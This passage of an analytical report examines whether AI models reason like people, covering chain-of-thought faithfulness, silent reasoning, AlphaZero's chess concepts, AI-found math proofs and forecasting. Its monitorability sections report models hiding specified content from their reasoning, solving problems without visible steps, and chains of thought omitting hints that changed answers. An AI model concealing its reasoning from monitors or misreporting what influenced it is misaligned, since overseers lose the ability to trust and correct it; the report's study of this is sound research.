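Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran the maze experiment, suspects that reasoning models rely on "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, training leaves traces of a vast number of worked examples blended in a model's parameters. When the model starts on a problem, it writes tokens that resemble parts of those examples, and these make a suitable solution more likely to follow. Kambhampati compares the tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory, which can help even if they describe nothing.

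His hypothesis would explain why irrelevant steps can work and why models have improved so steadily in mathematics and coding, where automatic checks can identify good examples to learn from. It also predicts that models will struggle with problems that need more steps than their training examples did. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on mazes with search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range but only 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. If the network had made errors at a constant rate per token, accuracy on the longer searches would have been roughly 50%. This supports the prediction, but only for a small network on one task.

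Even if Kambhampati is right, models might not be so different from people, who often solve a problem by remembering a similar one. He and his colleagues say their main argument is about whether the steps lead logically to the solution, not whether they are human-like, which they consider hard to pin down. The hypothesis does make human-like text weaker evidence of human-like thinking, because the text could imitate a person's reasoning while the answer came mostly from retrieval.

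### When the written steps matter

The best evidence that models use their written steps comes from harder problems. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. Accuracy fell sharply on tests that were hard for the models, especially when the mistake came early. On easy tests, even deleting the whole chain made little difference to accuracy.

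*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests which parts of the written steps a model needs. It needs the intermediate results, but not necessarily in a form that people can read. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 30 = 1,410, and 282 + 1,410 = 1,692, with some explanation in between. Removing everything except the numbers and symbols had little effect. The researchers also trained models to store each intermediate number in a single special token that means nothing to a reader. This worked better than the usual written steps for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but less well on problems with larger intermediate numbers.

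*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes reconciling these findings by treating the tokens as carrying the state of a calculation from one pass through the network to the next. It warns that the English words may not describe that state. An answer can then depend on a chain of thought that describes the process inaccurately. In the multiplication example, the words and the calculation probably agree, and the partial results are the ones a pupil would write. But the text doesn't show how the model got from 47 × 6 to 282, and the model could have used parallel paths like those Claude used for addition.

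Chains of thought also contain useful information about what models are doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors caught misbehaviour better by reading them than by looking only at actions. But a monitor can detect a model's plan without knowing whether the model carries it out as a person would.

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, makes a stronger claim. He told Quanta Magazine, about a mathematical proof by one of the company's models, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He argued that the model had used only its chain of thought, and that people don't use proof-checking software when they reason either. But working without such software doesn't show that the model's steps were like a person's. Outsiders also can't check the original chain of thought, because OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

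Bubeck also rejects a 2025 study in which researchers at Apple found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple problems. He blames the collapse on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. But he doesn't cite a published retest, and says it would be interesting to revisit the results.

His objection is plausible for Apple's study, which tested what particular models could solve. It is weaker against the maze experiment, which didn't depend on how any company had trained its reasoning models. The studies that deleted or altered steps need repeating on the latest models, but the leading American developers don't publish unedited chains of thought. Vankov and colleagues' test without written reasoning used GPT-OSS-120B, which is also older than GPT-5.5.

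### How people think aloud

According to Amii's article, which contrasts models with people, people's words usually match their thoughts when they think aloud. Psychologists put more conditions on this claim. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are paying attention to while they solve a problem, as long as nobody asks them to explain their thinking. People leave out steps that have become automatic, because they don't notice them. Explanations after the fact, like those Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing their stockings, are less reliable, because people may work out a plausible reason instead of remembering the real one.

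Claude's false account of its addition was also an explanation after the fact, so it is little evidence about whether chains of thought are accurate. But chains of thought can also leave out important influences. Amii describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models the same questions with and without a hint. When a model was right only with the hint, its chain of thought did not reliably mention the hint that had changed its answer. The shoppers also missed what had influenced them, so this doesn't distinguish models from people.

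A clearer difference is that models often do worse on hard problems without their written steps, whereas thinking aloud, in Ericsson and Simon's account, may slow people down but doesn't otherwise change how they solve a problem. A model's chain of thought is therefore more like working on paper than thinking aloud. Researchers could compare the two by interrupting people during a long written calculation, changing a digit in their notes, and giving models the same altered notes. If people and models caught and missed the same errors, that would be better evidence that they work through the problem in similar ways than similar wording would be.

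### Solving hard problems without writing

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe how several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

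This makes a readable solution weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer. If Astra writes a textbook solution to a ten-minute problem, it may not have needed the text to find the answer, just as a teacher who sees an answer immediately can still write out every line for a class. Written steps are more informative on problems that a model can't solve without them, but there are fewer of these problems as silent reasoning improves. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

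People can do some work silently, such as mental arithmetic, but few could solve a 40-minute competition problem without notes, and those who could would need a long series of thoughts. A model that answers immediately can take only as many sequential steps as its layers allow. It might do many parts of the work in parallel, or recognize a solution it has seen in another form. Parallel work would support the independent-route view. Recognition would be weaker evidence for it, because human experts also skip steps on familiar kinds of problem.

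In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained base models have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to a network's design also improved reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with perplexity. It also cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers before producing a token. If that report is correct, Astra has some of the recurrence that Dehaene and Naccache said LLMs lack.

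OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this wasn't intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Silent reasoning may therefore be a by-product of better prediction. As models get better at predicting mostly human text, they seem to depend less on the written steps that people need. This is a problem for a simple version of the reflection view, in which predicting people better should make a model work more like them. A defender of that view could reply that the model still takes the same steps inside the network.

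Researchers could test that reply with the Jacobian lens, which has already shown intermediate results appearing in order while Claude did a calculation silently. They could give a model the same problem with and without written steps, and check whether the results it writes in the first case also appear internally in the second. They could then replace one of those internal results and see whether the silent answer changes as the written steps predict. If it does, the chain of thought is a good guide to how the model solves that problem even when it writes nothing. If the model reaches the right answer through different results, the human-like text reflects how it learned to present a solution rather than how it found the answer.

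## Discoveries in mathematics and chess

A model can't copy a solution from human text if nobody has written one down. When it solves an unsolved problem, or finds a plan that experts would have rejected, the result therefore gives some indication of whether it extended human methods or used others. Chess is a useful comparison because AlphaZero learned it without training on human games.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

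AlphaZero combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that estimates how good each move is and who will win. The network starts with random parameters and is trained on games AlphaZero plays against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated values for concepts such as king safety. Many of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They then trained simple probes to predict those values from the network's activations.

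Many concepts became easy to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an early version of the study, reports that a probe accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. A second test is more informative, because a probe can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept. The researchers predicted AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win using only the difference in pieces. The best-fitting weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns and a bishop or knight about three.

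AlphaZero's piece values are some of the clearest evidence for the convergence view. Its developers gave it no values for the queen or any other piece, so the rules of the game must have led it to roughly the same values that people use.

AlphaZero also lacked the early human habit of almost always opening by advancing the king's pawn two squares, as the convergence view predicts for learners without human examples. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy of first moves, a measure of their variety, was only 0.33 bits. It rose to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's entropy fell during training from 4.32 bits, at which all 20 legal moves are equally likely, to 2.86. The comparison is imperfect because the human records come from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

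When two moves are about equally good, the task doesn't determine which one a learner will prefer. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two replies equally good. In two of four training runs, the model assigned about 90% of the probability to one reply, and in the remaining two it assigned over 85% to the other.

AlphaZero's resemblance to people may also have peaked. As it became stronger, a simple probe of its activations predicted Stockfish's assessment of threats more accurately at first, then less accurately. AlphaZero may have moved away from the human assessment, or it may have stored the same information in a form that the probe can't read.

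### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero selected with worse lines from its search, and identified patterns of activation that were stronger throughout the selected lines. They kept a pattern only if an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could reproduce them too well.

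Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an early version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
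|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles before the second test, so some of the gain could come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

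In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later come out ahead after giving up the queen, worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together, a sacrifice that would lose without the bishop's detour.

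Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined the two in a position where a person would follow the usual principles of developing pieces and protecting material. Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position.

People and AlphaZero also have different goals. People have limited time and play opponents who make mistakes, so they often simplify a winning position or complicate a drawn one. AlphaZero trained against itself, with no reward for winning quickly. The convergence view predicts shared methods only when the task is the same, and here the tasks differ slightly. The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because it kept only concepts that another network could learn.

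### The unit-distance problem

LLMs, by contrast, approach mathematics after training on much of what mathematicians have written. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946: among *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With sides one unit long, four points arranged as a square give four such pairs, and four points arranged as two equilateral triangles that share a side give five.

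For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. If the unit is the spacing of the grid, each inner point has four partners exactly one unit away. If the unit is five spacings, a point far from the edge has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanted steps to the four straight ones. With well-chosen units, the number of partners per point keeps growing with the grid, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs one unit apart would stay below *n*^(1+ε) once the number of points, *n*, was large enough.

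The model disproved this. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the model's proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians. In the paper's worked example, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The proof starts by writing each grid point (*x*, *y*) as the number *x* + *yi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Such numbers belong to a number field, a number system built by adding certain roots to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. It takes two for *a* + *bi*, and four if the field also includes √5. Erdős in effect used one field and made the grid larger, while the model kept the size of the region fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree. Fields of higher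 degree give grids in more dimensions, which the proof then projects onto the flat surface.

To see why this helps, suppose (with invented numbers) that each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners per point by 2. After *d* increases, there are *n* = 1,000^*d* points with about 2^*d* partners each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about *n*^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs grows roughly as *n*^1.1. The hard part is finding fields in which the number of partners grows fast enough. The model used an existing theory of infinite towers of fields to do this.

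### Is the argument human in kind?

Arul Shankar, one of the nine, considers the proof "very 'human'", though extremely ingenious. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial generalization of Erdős's grid. Most of the ideas were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the same experts had been assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's.

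Will Sawin explains that people missed it because the obvious generalization, replacing Erdős's field with another fixed field, always gives the same rate of growth as the original grid. That result gave them no reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but the idea intimidated him because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

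Several of the nine therefore attribute the model's success to persistence and breadth. Bloom notes that a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with number fields, and know the relevant theory. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems can explore difficult territory for longer without getting overwhelmed. These differences in stamina and knowledge don't require the model to use unfamiliar steps.

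Taste is harder to explain this way. According to Shankar, most of the model's chain of thought was about building a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A model that had learned mathematicians' judgement along with their techniques would probably have tried to prove it too. This is moderate evidence against a strong form of the reflection view. Shankar considers it possible that the model had good intuition, was willing to try long shots, or simply tended to attempt constructions, and reinforcement learning could have encouraged any of these.

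Gowers also proposes a measure of a proof's difficulty. If experts need a hint of *k* bits, then time *t* to work out the rest, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because a solver without the hint could try all 2^*k* possibilities. He thinks the hints needed here are short: to look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and let the degree grow. A mathematician who guesses the right 10-bit hint and a machine that works through all 1,024 possibilities could therefore write identical proofs. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model searched less efficiently than people do, but says much of its thinking may not appear there.

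### A route that mathematicians had overlooked

Another of Erdős's problems gives better evidence of a departure from human habits. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, so {6, 10, 15} is primitive and {3, 6, 10} is not. In 1966, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in a primitive set is large, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set is at most slightly more than 1. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the best earlier bound, published by Jared Lichtman in 2023, was about 40% higher. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model found a proof in about 80 minutes.

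*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the model's idea into a general method based on random chains of numbers. In one such chain, each step divides the current number by a power of a prime. From 12, the chain goes to 6 (28% probability), 3 (28%) or 4 (44%). These probabilities are log 2, log 2 and log 3, each divided by log 12, and they add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

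Every number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable random starting point, the probability that it passes through a large number *n* is close to 1/(*n* log *n*). The sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set therefore can't be much more than 1, as the conjecture states.

The weights come from the von Mangoldt function, a tool for studying primes that mathematicians had known for over a century. They seem to have overlooked this use of it since Erdős's first paper on primitive sets in 1935. According to gentic.news, mathematicians had always begun by translating such problems from analysis into probability, and the model did not. The finished method also uses probability, so the important difference may be the choice of weights. The Slop reports that Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that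 people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of convention.

The comparison with chess fits well because AlphaZero and GPT-5.4 Pro both used ideas that people already had, in situations where people's habits led them to try something else. AlphaZero had no human games to learn those habits from, but GPT-5.4 Pro had probably been trained on the literature that contained them. It seems to have learned mathematicians' tools without always learning their preferences about when to use them. The method also worked on other problems. Alexeev and colleagues used it to prove a second conjecture, dating from 1966, and to shorten an existing proof.

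### A proof that nobody understands yet

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for over 160 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

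In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, a reference to a 2016 move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that astonished its opponent and the commentators. The comparison fits the size of the shock but not yet the style of thinking, because Go players could see the surprising move on the board, while mathematicians still have to find the main idea in the proof.

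The length of the proof is also poor evidence that Claude thinks in an unfamiliar way, because the proof could contain a short, familiar argument. Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he had inflated the figure as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge expects to be unnecessary.

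In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people understanding and that this one doesn't. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't show how Claude found the proof. Neither does the fact that Alpöge also worked on it.

### Tidied proofs and selected successes

When people rewrite a model's proof to make it understandable, they can also make it look more human. Lichtman called the raw output for the primitive-set problem "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. For the unit-distance problem, people at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding tool, to improve the model's write-up before the nine mathematicians simplified the argument. The model had used several primes and balanced them in a complicated way. Sawin saw that one prime was enough, so the style of the polished proof is partly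 his.

Even an unedited proof shows why a result is true but not how its author found it. Gowers's idea of hints suggests a fairer comparison. Researchers could give mathematicians and models the same unsolved problems, reveal the same hints one at a time, and record when each succeeds. If the same hints helped both, they would probably be searching in similar ways. If models needed no hint to question a popular conjecture but more help to invent a new concept, the results would show where the two differ more precisely than finished proofs do.

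Famous successes also give a biased picture. Wood points out that the unit-distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Another of the nine, Daniel Litt, observes that mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some.

Counting how many problems on a ranked list have been solved avoids some of this bias. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

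The count also tests a suspicion that Gowers raised in May. He was relieved that the unit-distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so models are not succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples. But the share of counterexamples is a crude measure of method, since the unit-distance counterexample needed a sophisticated argument, and a long search can also end in a proof.

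Records for elliptic curves show how much a model can achieve with a method people developed. These curves have equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement in 18 years. Epoch AI, a research group, set rank 30 as a challenge, hoping that an AI could meet it only with a useful new idea. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* credits Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, with curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. By November 2026 the record was at least 32. According to a November report in Quanta Magazine, the searches that broke the record used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

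## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI surpassing people

The elliptic-curve records show that a model can beat the best human result with a method people invented, so knowing whether models think like people isn't enough to predict when, or whether, they will surpass people. But knowing this does affect where forecasters should expect models to stay weak and what might slow them down.

### What each view predicts

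| | Reflection view | Independent-route view | Convergence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace near the human level** | Fast up to the best human work, slower beyond it | No change at the human level | Slows only where the task gets harder for any learner |
| **Strengths and gaps** | Strong where people wrote down their methods, weak where they didn't | Some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and the reverse | Much the same tasks are hard for both, increasingly so as models improve |
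| **When new human text runs short** | Progress slows | No prediction, because the view concerns likeness and not origin | Other data about the same world or task can replace text |
| **What reinforcement learning can add** | More reliable use of human methods, but few new ones | Methods that people don't use | Methods the task favours, including human ones the model never saw |

Each of these predictions depends on a further assumption. The reflection view implies a slowdown only if copying remains the main source of ability and models gain little from combining what different people know. The prediction from the independent-route view holds only if a model's procedures keep working on harder problems. A model that adds by estimating the total might do well on two-digit numbers but badly on twenty-digit ones, which a patient pupil can add on paper. On the convergence view, the pace depends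 on how much better than people it is possible to be at a task. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no learner can surpass them, but AlphaZero could improve a great deal on human chess.

The predictions about gaps assume that a lack of practice doesn't explain them. People spend a lifetime looking at overlapping objects, so a model that sees them badly might still see as people do after equal practice. A shortage of text matters only if nothing replaces it, and developers already use text written by other models and problems that a program can check. The reflection view has to assume that these mostly recycle what people wrote. For reinforcement learning, the independent-route view assumes that training rewards right answers regardless of the steps, while the convergence view assumes that a model will find the favoured method through its attempts.

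To forecast a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold for surpassing people and a pace of progress, neither of which depends on whether the model thinks like a person. Suppose the threshold is a score 20 points above today's best model on some index. At 14 points a year, AI would reach it in about 17 months, and at twice that pace in about nine. A model that reasoned exactly as a mathematician does could still outpace the mathematician, since at 50 times the speed it would do a year of the same work in about a week.

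### One scale or many

Forecasts often place AI systems on a line from narrow tools through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that no such line exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

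Two forecasters could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AI has surpassed people, and therefore about the date, if they weight abilities differently. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 60 in vision, while a person scores 70 and 95. If the two abilities count equally, the person is ahead by 82.5 to 77.5. If mathematics counts twice as much as vision, the model is ahead by about 83 to 78.

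Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but have small working memories and struggle with abstract logic, so a scale built around human strengths would favour people. An IQ test would not fix this, because a high score may go along with other abilities in people, but nothing guarantees that it would in a machine.

They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be outwardly familiar, by behaving as people do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. Inward familiarity is close to what this report means by likeness. They expect AI to be strange in both ways, with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. They argue that such errors don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show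 that people lack it.

A single scale still has a good defence. A model that was better than people at every task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. AI could then surpass people at a definite point, when it overtook them at the last remaining task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ. But a difference in architecture explains only why people and machines have different abilities, not why people must stay ahead in any of them.

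The scale could also be useful before that point. If models that do well on one test usually do well on others, a single number summarizes them well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, relies on this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single number loses less information when abilities are more closely correlated. Their objection is strongest when the comparison includes people. Models built and trained in similar ways may be easy to rank on a single scale, but that scale may have no sensible place for a person, whose abilities are correlated differently.

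### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around AI's uneven abilities. It asks questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had got it wrong. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task.

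On single tries, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five averaged 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its errors at random would do this only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions.

Models from different companies often fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. The models seem to share a weakness that comes from their design or training data.

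An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to errors in visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. More reasoning did little to help with vision. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

People and models found different questions hard. People were most accurate on vision questions (84%, compared with an average of 83% for the models) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%, compared with 98%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The human figures come from a larger set of draft questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The researchers were also looking for questions that models fail and people find simple, which may exaggerate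 the contrast.

This is a strange profile in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, and it counts against the prediction that the same things will be hard for human-level models as for people. But it doesn't decide between the other two views. People rarely write down how they tell overlapping keys apart, so the reflection view also predicts weak vision. A convergence theorist can attribute the weakness to people having far more visual experience.

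The exam is weaker evidence that people are more reliable. On the final questions, people working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues never asked these people to repeat a question or try its other versions. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Some human errors also resembled the models'. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and models sometimes accepted false premises too.

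The exam also shows that models with similar scores on a single scale can differ widely in consistency. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on its index. On the exam's consistency score, Astra got 92% and Fable got 74%. Refusals and answers that ran out of space explain only about 3 of the 18 points between them.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

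If copying people limits what a model can do, reinforcement learning is the most obvious way past that limit, but researchers disagree about whether it works. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the sharpening view, that training makes a model's existing solutions more likely, from the creation view, that training can produce new ones.

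The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of its tries and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of its tries but never solves B. With one try at each, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 3.5%. With 256 tries at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. The trained model's pass@256 is 50%, about half the base model's, although the trained model is far more useful.

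Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few tries, but their base models overtook them, often within tens or hundreds of tries. In one experiment, training raised the share of problems solved on a single try from 26% to 43%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems its base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, did not produce new ways of reasoning.

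A base model with hundreds of tries may sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if another model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 tries. But lucky answers don't fully explain what Yue and colleagues found, because they saw the same pattern in coding, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 hard school-level problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24.

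Small controlled experiments show more clearly what training changes. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Working forwards suits a question such as "Start with 7, add 3 and multiply by 4", while working backwards suits one that gives the result and asks for the starting number. Models taught both methods learned to pick the right one and answered at least 95% of the puzzles correctly. Those taught only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the missing method.

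Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did see new procedures in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters, so they knew everything it had learned. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". During reinforcement learning, the network began to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, and it reused many such shortcuts. Before this training, it solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 tries, and none at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

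The shortcuts were new, but they combined rules the network already knew. The harder problems were hard mainly because the step-by-step solution didn't fit in the space allowed, so a base model with more space might have solved some of them. The experiment therefore shows that training can find more efficient procedures, but not that the problems were unsolvable without it.

Reinforcement learning may add more to a model's abilities when the model uses tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions where the result of one search determined the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 tries at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the base model couldn't and failed on one that it could. Training the model to imitate expert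 searches on the same training questions lowered the total by four. A net gain of four questions from reinforcement learning is weak evidence.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to this dispute depends on the base model. If the model already finds full solutions occasionally, training makes them common. If it knows each step but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If it lacks a necessary step, it first needs other training. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when they never produced a full solution. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found real gains only on problems slightly beyond what a model could already do.

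This is the most convincing reading of the evidence, though nearly all the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best. It also means that the sharpening view implies less of a limit than it seems to. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ tries, which in practice means never. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it would succeed 37% of the time. No single step is new, but the model can now complete a proof that it couldn't before, and that perhaps no person has completed.

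With unlimited tries, a base model could produce almost any solution, just as a chess program that moves at random could, in principle, play every game AlphaZero ever played. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they used numbers of tries that someone could actually run. Forecasts should depend on whether training makes a solution common enough to use. A solution the base model can already produce doesn't necessarily follow human steps, as the circuits for addition suggest.

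### The record so far

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15, and noted that this roughly coincided with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. If the best score had risen 14 points a year from the first reasoning models' score of about 137, it would have been about 167 by then, so the record was about six months ahead of that trend.

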